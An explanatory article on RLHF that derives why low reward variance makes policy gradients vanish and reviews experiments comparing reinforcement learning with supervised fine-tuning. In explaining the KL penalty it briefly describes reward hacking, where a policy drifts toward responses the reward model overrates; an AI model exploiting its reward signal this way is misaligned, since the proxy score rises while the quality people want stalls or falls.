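# Reward variance, vanishing gradients and what makes a reward model an effective teacher

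## How a reward model trains a language model, and the two ways to measure it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgments of their responses. It suits qualities that people can recognize more easily than they can define by a rule, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any response a numerical score. An algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it as one of three kinds of training that now follow pretraining. The other two are imitation of good responses and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score comes from a check,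 such as whether the final answer is correct.

The language model receives only the reward model's scores, not the judgments behind them, so its training depends heavily on the reward model. Developers mostly evaluate accuracy, the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model must also give clearly different scores to the responses the language model is likely to produce, because the language model learns only from differences between scores.

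### Imitation, comparison, reinforcement

A pretrained language model continues text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with a list of similar questions, to use Lambert's example. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model to imitate responses that people wrote or selected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the training stages that later work followed. Its InstructGPT models are long out of date, but those stages are still the standard way to explain the method. For the first stage, SFT, about 40 contractors wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts.

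Imitation is limited because good responses are slow and expensive to write, and qualities such as politeness or creativity have no single correct response to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparing two responses is often much easier than writing an ideal one. The second stage therefore collects comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers removed its last layer, which chooses the next token (a word or a piece of one), and trained the model to output a single number instead.

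To turn rankings into scores they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for a prompt $x$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. When the scores differ by 1 point, it predicts that people prefer the higher-scoring response about 73 percent of the time, and when they differ by 3 points, about 95 percent. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the response that people preferred and $y_l$ the one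 they rejected. This loss is large when the rejected response has the higher score, and it falls toward zero as the preferred response's score rises above the rejected one's.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Comparisons can therefore determine scores only relative to one another. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own responses averaged zero.

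The third stage is the reinforcement learning proper, and in it the language model goes by the name of *policy*. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and an action here is a complete response. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and the episode is over. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, with no human labels at all. In the notation of Razin and colleagues, the quantity to maximize is

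$$\phi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)\big] - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The objective is the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting point, averaged over the set $S$ of training prompts. The starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy comes to favor responses that were rare under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

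The penalty is there because $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ stands in for a *ground truth reward* $r_{\mathrm{G}}$, which the theory assumes lies behind people's preferences. The ground truth reward is the score that training is meant to raise, but nobody can compute it directly. Training instead raises the reward model's score, also called the proxy reward, in the hope that the ground truth reward rises too. A policy that strays too far can end up producing responses that the reward model overrates. The proxy reward then keeps rising while the ground truth reward stalls or falls, which is called reward hacking. The size of the penalty is a matter of judgment. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a coefficient of 0.05 for most training runs and 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models, on the reasoning that a better reward model is harder to exploit. Lambert observes that many developers switch the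 penalty off entirely when training on verifiable rewards.

### The gradient sees only advantages

To raise the expected score, an algorithm needs the direction in which to move the parameters. Take one prompt and leave the KL term aside. The expected score is a sum over all responses, each score weighted by its probability, and the parameters affect only the probabilities. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, the gradient of the sum becomes an average:

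$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

Rewriting the gradient as an average makes it possible to estimate it by sampling, without adding up all the responses a language model might give. The score multiplies the vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which points in the direction that makes response $y$ more likely.

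One more step brings out what the scores contribute. The probabilities of all responses sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the policy's responses is exactly zero. Subtracting the same number from every score for a prompt therefore leaves the gradient as it was. The natural number to subtract is the average score, and the result is the *advantage*:

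$$A(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y')\big], \qquad \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

A response with a positive advantage pushes the parameters toward making it more likely, and one with a negative advantage pushes them toward making it less likely. If a response scores 0.9 and the average for that prompt is also 0.9, its advantage is zero and it contributes nothing to the update. The policy gradient, like the Bradley-Terry loss, therefore depends on the differences between scores and not on their level.

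Common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the average reward and how they limit the size of each update. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which Ouyang and colleagues used, trains an additional network to predict the average. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave One Out) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the mean score of the others. If three responses score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the last has an advantage of 0.6, because the other two average 0.3. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), popular for training on reasoning tasks, also compares each response with the group sampled for the same prompt.

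All three algorithms learn from *on-policy* responses, which the policy in training has just produced (PPO may reuse a batch for a few steps). Responses from other sources, such as another model or a published benchmark, are *off-policy*. This distinction matters for both measures below.

### Accuracy counts correct rankings

Accuracy is the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the ground truth. For a prompt $x$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs of responses, Razin and colleagues define it as

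$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,\mathcal{D}}(r_{\mathrm{RM}}) = \Pr_{\{y,y'\} \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[ \mathrm{sign}\big(r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y')\big) = \mathrm{sign}\big(r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y')\big) \Big]$$

The sign function returns 1, 0 or −1, so a tie counts as correct only if the ground truth is also tied. For a set of prompts, accuracy is the mean over the set. When the ground truth is unavailable, human choices are used instead, but these are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another on 72.6 percent of comparisons. In a test with five groups of contractors, reward models predicted the choices of the groups whose data they were trained on 72.4 percent of the time, and those of the held-out group 69.6 percent of the time. A reward model with an accuracy in the low seventies on such data therefore agrees with people about as often as they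 agree with each other.

The definition doesn't specify which pairs to use, and the choice can change which reward model appears more accurate. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for one policy, a version of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and varied the source of the training pairs. A separate high-quality reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the ground truth. The reward model trained only on pairs from the policy itself correctly ranked 66.0 percent of on-policy pairs and 63.0 percent of pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The one trained only on UltraFeedback pairs correctly ranked 58.7 percent of on-policy pairs and 76.2 percent of UltraFeedback pairs. A benchmark built on responses like UltraFeedback's would therefore rate the second reward model well above the first, even though the second is less accurate on the policy's own responses, which are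 the ones it would score when used to train the policy.

### Reward variance measures how far apart the scores lie

Accuracy takes no account of distance. A response that leads by a hair counts as much as one that leads by a mile. The second measure, reward variance, is about distance alone:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[ \big( r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y')] \big)^2 \Big]$$

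The expression inside the large brackets is the advantage squared, so reward variance is the average squared advantage for one prompt. Its square root, the reward standard deviation, is in the same units as the scores. The formula includes the policy but not the ground truth, so the same reward model can have a high variance for one language model and a low variance for another.

An equivalent form is easier to picture. Draw two responses $y$ and $y'$ independently from the policy. Expanding the square of their score difference gives $2\,\mathbb{E}[r^2] - 2\,(\mathbb{E}[r])^2$ on average, which is twice the variance. Hence

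$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[ \big(r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y')\big)^2 \Big]$$

Reward variance is half the mean squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled from the policy. It is high when the policy often produces pairs of responses that the reward model scores far apart. Responses that the policy rarely produces barely affect it, whatever scores the reward model gives them.

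The variances of different reward models can be meaningfully compared only on a common scale. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 without changing accuracy, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* notes that reward models trained under different settings can have very different output ranges. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same scale before measuring variance. The one trained only on the policy's own responses then had a variance of 0.630. The one trained only on UltraFeedback pairs had better off-policy accuracy but about half the variance, 0.314. The researchers also built an artificial reward model by squeezing the ground-truth scores together without changing their order. It had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111.

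Reward variance is different from the variance of the gradient estimate, which reinforcement learning practitioners work to reduce. An algorithm estimates the policy gradient from a handful of sampled responses, so the estimate varies around the true gradient from one sample to the next. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces this variance. Subtracting the average score usually does too, and Lambert presents it as a way to cut noise without altering the expected gradient. Neither step changes reward variance, which depends on the policy and the scores, not on how many responses are sampled.

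### One prompt, five responses, two reward models

A small example shows how the two measures differ. Suppose a prompt has only five possible responses. The policy gives the fifth with probability one in a million. It gives the first four with the probabilities below, which sum to 1 if we ignore the fifth.

| Response | Probability | Ground truth reward | Reward model P | Reward model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
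| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.98 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.96 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.94 | −0.1 |
| E | 0.000001 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The expected ground truth reward starts at −0.05. A policy that always answered A would reach 0.9, so there is plenty of room to improve.

Reward model P ranks all 10 pairs correctly, while reward model Q ranks 7 correctly. Q correctly puts A first and E last but reverses the order of B, C and D. Its on-policy accuracy, measured on pairs of different responses drawn from this policy, is only about 26 percent. About three quarters of those pairs contain two of B, C and D, and Q ranks all of them incorrectly.

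Reward variance ranks P and Q in the opposite order from accuracy. Under P, the average score is 0.966, the four common responses all score within 0.034 of it, and the variance is about 0.0003 (standard deviation 0.018). Under Q, the average is −0.1 and A scores a full point above it. The variance is about 0.116 (standard deviation 0.34), roughly 350 times as large, and nearly all of it comes from pairs that include A. If P's scores are treated as Bradley-Terry scores, they imply that people would choose A over B 50.5 percent of the time, yet accuracy counts that pair as fully correct.

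P's variance is low even though its scores span the whole range from −1 to 1, slightly more than Q's, whose top score is 0.9. Stretching P's scores to raise the variance would push them out of that range. The gap between D and E takes up nearly all of the range. If an algorithm samples eight responses at a time, E will appear in about one group out of 125,000, and its score of almost 2 points below the other responses adds only about 1 percent to P's tiny variance.

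So under P, every advantage has the right sign, but none is larger than 0.034 among the responses the policy actually gives. Q gives A an advantage of 1.0, but it gives B, the second-best response, the most negative advantage of the four. If we train two identical copies of this policy, one on P and the other on Q, with the same algorithm and step size, which copy's ground truth reward rises faster?

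## Why the gradient shrinks when responses score alike

At the first training step, for a small step size $\eta$, expected ground truth reward rises by about $0.0074\,\eta$ for the copy trained on Q and $0.0014\,\eta$ for the copy trained on P. P's gradient points in nearly the right direction but is only about one sixteenth as long as Q's. Low reward variance likewise forces the policy gradient to be short in any language model that picks its tokens by softmax. The reason is easiest to see in the five-response example, where we can write down the whole gradient.

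### The exact gradient for five responses

A tabular policy gives each response $y$ its own adjustable number $\theta_y$, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y) = \frac{e^{\theta_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta_{y'}}}$$

Raising $\theta_y$ makes $y$ more likely and every other response less likely. In terms of log-probabilities, the derivative of $\log \pi_\theta(y')$ with respect to $\theta_y$ is $1 - \pi_\theta(y)$ if $y' = y$, and $-\pi_\theta(y)$ otherwise. Write $V$ for the expected reward on the prompt, and put this derivative into the policy gradient formula. The $-\pi_\theta(y)$ part appears for every response, so it multiplies the average advantage, which is zero. What remains is

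$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi_\theta(y)\, A(y)$$

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) bases its analysis of tabular policies on this formula. The formula gives the following entries for P and Q.

| Response | Probability | Advantage under P | Gradient entry under P | Advantage under Q | Gradient entry under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
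| A | 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.0034 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.014 | 0.0042 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.006 | −0.0024 | −0.1 | −0.04 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.026 | −0.0052 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| E | 0.000001 | −1.966 | −0.000002 | −0.9 | −0.0000009 |

The norm of the gradient (its length as a vector) is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is about 0.008 for P and 0.12 for Q.

The gradient's direction also matters, and P's is better. It is within about 9 degrees of the gradient of the ground truth reward, while Q's is about 70 degrees off, mostly because Q pushes B down. P would be the better teacher at this step if both gradients had the same norm, but Q's norm is so much larger that the ground truth reward rises more than five times as fast under Q.

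A gradient entry can be small because the advantage is small, as for A to D under P, or because the response is rare. E has an advantage of almost −2, but the policy gives E with probability one in a million, and softmax multiplies the advantage by that probability. If the adjustable parameters were the probabilities themselves, the derivative for each response would be its reward, however rare the response. Softmax therefore contributes to the vanishing gradient, along with the reward model.

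### A bound for any softmax policy

A real language model doesn't have a separate parameter for each response, so the exact formula no longer applies. A bound on the norm is still within reach. Start from the general formula, writing $g(y)$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$:

$$\nabla_\theta V = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\, g(y)\big]$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product. It can't exceed the root mean square of one factor times the root mean square of the other. Hence

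$$\|\nabla_\theta V\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[A(x,y)^2\big]} \cdot \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\|g(y)\|^2\big]} \;=\; \mathrm{STD}(x) \cdot \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\|g(y)\|^2\big]}$$

The first factor is the reward standard deviation, since reward variance is the average squared advantage. The second factor depends only on the policy. If it were unbounded, a small standard deviation wouldn't guarantee a small gradient, so we still have to show that softmax bounds it.

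The model writes a response of $L$ tokens one at a time. At position $l$ the network computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into a vector of probabilities $p_l$. The log-probability of the whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so $g(y)$ is a sum of $L$ pieces:

$$g(y) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} g_l, \qquad g_l = J_l^\top (e_{y_l} - p_l)$$

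Here $e_{y_l}$ is a vector with a 1 for the token the model produced and 0 everywhere else. $J_l$ is the Jacobian of the logits, a matrix that records how much each logit changes with each parameter. Let $\gamma$ be the largest factor by which any of these Jacobians can stretch a vector.

The difference $e_{y_l} - p_l$ is never large. Its squared norm, averaged over the sampled token, is $1 - \sum_v p_l(v)^2$, where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. This is at most 1, so the average of $\|g_l\|^2$ is at most $\gamma^2$.

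The pieces also don't reinforce one another on average. Given the tokens so far, the average of $e_{y_l}$ is exactly $p_l$, so the average of $g_l$ is zero. When we expand the square of the sum, every product of pieces from two different positions therefore averages to zero, and only the $L$ squared norms survive. They add up to at most $L\gamma^2$, which gives

$$\|\nabla_\theta V\| \;\le\; \sqrt{L}\;\gamma\;\mathrm{STD}(x)$$

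For a given policy, $L$ and $\gamma$ are fixed, so the upper bound on the gradient norm is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores. The bound shrinks as the scores of the likely responses move closer together, and if all responses score the same, the gradient is exactly zero. In the tabular example, $L$ and $\gamma$ both equal 1, so the bound equals the standard deviation, which is 0.018 for P and 0.34 for Q. The actual gradient norms are slightly less than half these bounds.

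The bound is only an upper limit, so a high standard deviation permits a large gradient but doesn't guarantee one. For example, a tabular policy might spread its probability evenly over a million responses, half with reward 1 and half with −1. The standard deviation is 1, the maximum for rewards between −1 and 1, yet each gradient entry has magnitude one millionth and the norm is 0.001. A neural network reduces this problem because its responses share parameters. An update that favors one good response usually favors similar ones, so their contributions to the gradient can add up.

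### The published theorem

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, were the first to identify low reward standard deviation as a general cause of vanishing gradients in this kind of training. For rewards between −1 and 1, their theorem reads

$$\|\nabla_\theta V\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{STD}(x)^{2/3}$$

Their proof instead splits the responses into those whose reward lies within some distance $c$ of the average and those farther away. The near group has small advantages, so it contributes at most $2L\gamma c$ to the gradient norm. The far group may have large advantages, but Chebyshev's inequality limits its total probability to $\mathrm{STD}^2/c^2$, and so its contribution to $4L\gamma\,\mathrm{STD}^2/c^2$. Reducing $c$ lowers the first limit but raises the second. Setting $c = \mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$ makes both proportional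 to $\mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$, and adding them gives a bound of $6L\gamma\,\mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$.

Rewards between −1 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 1, so the Cauchy-Schwarz bound is always smaller than the published one, by a factor of at least $6\sqrt{L}$. For responses of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 0.001, the Cauchy-Schwarz bound on the gradient norm is $0.01\gamma$, while the published bound is $6\gamma$. Both go to zero with the standard deviation, so they support the same conclusion.

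Neither bound gives a usable number for a real model without an estimate of $\gamma$, which can change during training. The bounds are better read as describing one policy at a fixed point in training. Whatever the network, the gradient on a prompt must be small if the reward variance on that prompt is low enough.

### The KL penalty and PPO

The training objective usually includes a KL penalty, which the argument so far leaves out. Razin and colleagues (2025) extend the theorem by folding the penalty into the score. Each response then receives

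$$r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and the bound depends on the variance of this adjusted score. When training starts, the policy equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the logarithm is zero for every response, and the adjusted variance is just the reward variance. Later on, the penalty can produce some variance of its own even where the reward model gives identical scores. That doesn't help learning, since the gradient it creates only pulls the policy back toward its starting point.

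PPO needs a separate argument because it optimizes a modified objective. It samples a batch of responses from the policy with parameters $\bar\theta$ and may then take several gradient steps on that batch. For each response, it computes the ratio of the current probability to the probability under $\bar\theta$. Once the ratio moves more than $\delta$ away from 1 in the direction that the advantage favors, PPO *clips* it, and the response stops contributing to the gradient.

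For this clipped objective $V_{\mathrm{PPO}}$, Razin and colleagues (2023) prove

$$\|\nabla_\theta V_{\mathrm{PPO}}\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma \left( \mathrm{STD}(x)^{2/3} + \frac{2}{\delta}\, \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\bar\theta}\big) \right)$$

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities. It is 0 when the policies agree and 1 when they have no responses in common. The extra term accounts for the gradient that clipping removes. PPO clips a response only if its probability has changed by a factor of more than $1+\delta$ or less than $1-\delta$, and such responses can't have much total probability if the two policies are close.

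At the start of each PPO iteration the two policies are identical, so the extra term is zero and PPO's gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient. The term can look large during the iteration. With $\delta = 0.2$, a total variation distance of 0.01 adds 0.1 inside the brackets, about as much as a standard deviation of 0.03.

This is mostly slack in the proof. Cauchy-Schwarz works on PPO directly. PPO measures advantages against the average reward under the old policy, and their mean square under the current policy is the reward variance plus the squared change in average reward since the batch began. Clipping can only remove terms from that sum. So

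$$\|\nabla_\theta V_{\mathrm{PPO}}\| \;\le\; \sqrt{L}\;\gamma\,\sqrt{\mathrm{STD}(x)^2 + \big(V(\theta) - V(\bar\theta)\big)^2}$$

If the current policy's responses score nearly alike and the average has barely moved, PPO has almost nothing to follow.

### Varied responses and poor scores

Researchers knew of vanishing policy gradients before 2023, but mainly in a narrower case. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) observes that any nearly deterministic softmax policy has a gradient close to zero. The variance bound covers this case because a policy that almost always gives the same response almost always gets the same score. If the policy gives one response with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the reward variance is at most $4\varepsilon$.

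A policy can produce many different responses and still have low reward variance, because the variance depends only on how much their scores differ. Mei and colleagues give a small example with three actions and rewards of 5, 4 and 4. The policy chooses the best action with probability $2\varepsilon$ and splits the rest almost evenly between the other two. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, its average reward is almost a full point below the best, but the gradient norm is about 0.0024.

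The best action is too rare to noticeably affect the gradient. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, explains slow softmax training in general the same way.

Mei and colleagues also prove a bound from below. For a tabular policy with a single best response $y^*$,

$$\|\nabla_\theta V\| \;\ge\; \pi_\theta(y^*)\,\big(r(y^*) - V\big)$$

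The right-hand side is the gradient entry for $y^*$, and a vector is at least as long as any one of its entries. A small gradient in a tabular policy therefore means that the best response is rare, that the training reward has little left to gain, or both. In the three-action example, the best response is rare. With P, A is not especially rare, but the policy's expected reward under P is already within 0.034 of the maximum. The gradient is therefore small even though the ground truth reward is still low.

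None of the upper bounds includes the average reward. A prompt whose likely responses all score about −0.6 has the same upper bound on its gradient as one whose likely responses all score about 0.9, if the spread is the same. A small gradient does no harm when the responses are already good, but when they are poor it means that training barely changes the model where improvement is most needed. Razin and colleagues (2023) expect such poor prompts in two common situations: when training tries to reverse an existing behavior of the model, and when the task calls for text unlike what the model saw in pretraining. In both, nearly all the likely responses may be about equally bad.

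They think near-determinism itself is unlikely to be a problem for language models, which spread their probability over many responses. That seems right at the start of training. It may be less true later, because softmax policies can quickly become nearly deterministic during optimization, as Agarwal and colleagues point out.

Agarwal and colleagues describe another cause. In a long chain of decisions with a reward only at the end, the gradient can shrink exponentially with the length of the chain, even if the policy gives every action a reasonable chance at every step. Razin and colleagues set this case aside because they treat a complete response as a single action. When the response is treated that way, however, the cause is again low reward variance. If a response earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the policy is correct once in 10,000 attempts, the reward standard deviation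 is about 0.01.

In theory, natural policy gradient would avoid part of the problem. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix that describes how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. For a tabular policy, this cancels the factor $\pi_\theta(y)$ and leaves only the advantage, so a rare good response gets as strong a push as a common one. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the number of steps the algorithm needs to come near the optimum doesn't grow with the number of actions.

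But the matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 2.8 billion parameters it has about $8 \times 10^{18}$ entries. Razin and colleagues (2025) call the method impractical for large language models. The method also wouldn't help much with P, whose advantages for the common responses are already tiny.

### Why imitation keeps its gradient

Supervised fine-tuning can make fast progress on exactly the prompts where reinforcement learning stalls. Suppose someone supplies a response $y^*$ and the model trains to imitate it by minimizing $-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$. The parameters then move along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$. Now suppose reinforcement learning pursues the same goal, with a reward of 1 for $y^*$ and 0 for everything else. The expected reward is just the probability of $y^*$, and its gradient is

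$$\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

Both gradients point the same way, but the one from reinforcement learning is $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ times as long as the other. If the policy gives $y^*$ once in a million attempts, the reinforcement learning gradient is a millionth as long.

The factor appears because reinforcement learning averages over the policy's own responses, so the policy has to produce $y^*$ before it can be rewarded for it. In supervised fine-tuning, the data always contain $y^*$, however low its probability under the model.

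In the five-response example, the imitation gradient toward A has entries 0.9, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.2 for A to D. Its norm is about 1.05, more than 130 times that of the policy gradient under P. For E, the response that the policy almost never gives, the imitation gradient is slightly larger, with a norm of about 1.14. The imitation gradient has to shrink only when the policy already matches the supplied responses. Razin and colleagues (2023) write that the supervised gradient "need not vanish" unless the loss is nearly minimal. It could still vanish in some networks if the Jacobians are small.

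The drawback of this strong gradient is that it does not depend on how good the supplied response is. Supervised training would promote E, the worst of the five responses, as readily as A.

### Why Adam doesn't rescue a single prompt

Most developers use Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large that parameter's recent gradients have been. If all gradients shrink by a factor of 16, Adam's updates stay about the same size, which can make a small gradient seem harmless.

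But Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, which mixes many prompts. Suppose a language model trains on two prompts at once, and their gradients have norms of 0.008 and 0.12, like those of P and Q. The batch gradient is the average of the two vectors. Adam may enlarge this average, but it can't enlarge one prompt's share without the other's, because both prompts affect the same parameters. After rescaling, the low-variance prompt still contributes about one fifteenth as much as the other. Raising the learning rate doesn't help either, because it also scales both contributions together.

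The model's responses to the low-variance prompt then change mostly because of updates from other prompts. These updates may help, if the prompts call for similar skills, or they may hurt. Razin and colleagues (2023) used Adam in their main experiments, and low-variance prompts still lagged behind.

The argument depends on some prompts having much lower reward variance than others. If every prompt in the batch had equally low variance, Adam could make up for much of the shrinkage in the gradient, as multiplying all rewards by a constant would. The argument also depends on prompts sharing parameters. In a tabular policy, each prompt has its own logits and Adam rescales each logit separately, so a low-variance prompt would get updates of normal size. The tabular case is misleading here because language models share nearly all their parameters across prompts.

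## Evidence that low-variance prompts stall, and what supervised training repairs

In 2023, Razin and colleagues looked for the predicted stall in GRUE, a public benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. They used PPO with Adam to train GPT-2 on two of the datasets and T5-base on the other five. Both models are tiny by current standards. On three datasets, many prompts began with a low average reward and almost no reward variance. Reinforcement learning raised the rewards for these prompts only a little, much less than SFT did.

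### Seven datasets and two small models

The researchers sampled ten responses to each of 5,000 training prompts per dataset and recorded the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. On IMDB, where the task is to continue a film review, the reward came from a sentiment classifier. On the other six datasets, it measured how closely a response matched a reference text.

The three datasets with many low-variance prompts were NarrativeQA (answer a question about a passage), ToTTo (describe a table in one sentence) and CommonGen (write a sentence that uses given words). The pretrained model often ignored the task and continued the prompt instead. Such continuations may differ a lot in wording, but they all match the reference about equally badly.

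The first two columns of numbers below are correlations between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and how much its average reward changes during training. The last three columns are average rewards on the training prompts.

| Dataset | Correlation, reinforcement learning | Correlation, SFT | Reward before training | Reward after reinforcement learning | Reward after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
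| NarrativeQA | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 |
| ToTTo | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 |
| CommonGen | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| IWSLT 2017 (translation) | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 |
| DailyDialog (conversation) | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
| IMDB | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

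On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning changed rewards more for high-variance prompts than for low-variance ones, while for SFT the initial variance hardly mattered. On IMDB, the correlation between initial variance and reward change is high under both methods because most low-variance prompts already had a high reward, which left little to change. CommonGen is the weakest case for the theory, with a correlation of only 0.18 despite many low-variance prompts.

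Reinforcement learning also did worse relative to SFT on the datasets where low-variance prompts were more common. The comparison somewhat favors SFT, because on six of the seven datasets SFT trains on the same texts that the reward uses as references. But reinforcement learning still reached a higher training reward than SFT on IWSLT and DailyDialog, where SFT had this advantage too. The datasets differ in too many ways for this comparison to establish what causes the gap, so the researchers also ran controlled experiments.

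### Exact gradients rule out bad sampling

A prompt could stall even if its true gradient were large, because the few sampled responses may miss the good ones. This problem, called insufficient exploration, is hard to distinguish from a vanishing gradient on GRUE because nobody can add up the rewards of all possible texts.

Razin and colleagues therefore turned to classification, where a response is one of a few labels. They could look up the reward of every label and compute the gradient exactly, without sampling. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10) and pairs of sentences with similarity ratings (STS-B), and trained a different small network on each.

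In the first phase, each network trained on several labels per example, five for the images and three for the sentence pairs, until it gave those labels roughly equal probability. In the second phase, only one label per example was correct, with a reward of 1, and every other label had a reward of −1. For 90 percent of the examples, the correct label was among those from the first phase, so the network already chose it fairly often and the reward variance was high. For the other 10 percent, the correct label was new. The network almost never chose it, so nearly every response received −1 and the reward variance was low.

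Reinforcement learning reached a high reward on the high-variance examples but did not do so in a reasonable time on the low-variance ones. Supervised finetuning (SFT) quickly reached the maximum reward on both. Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent made the stall worse. The low-variance examples also stalled when wrong labels earned 0.5 instead of −1, so a low starting reward was not the cause.

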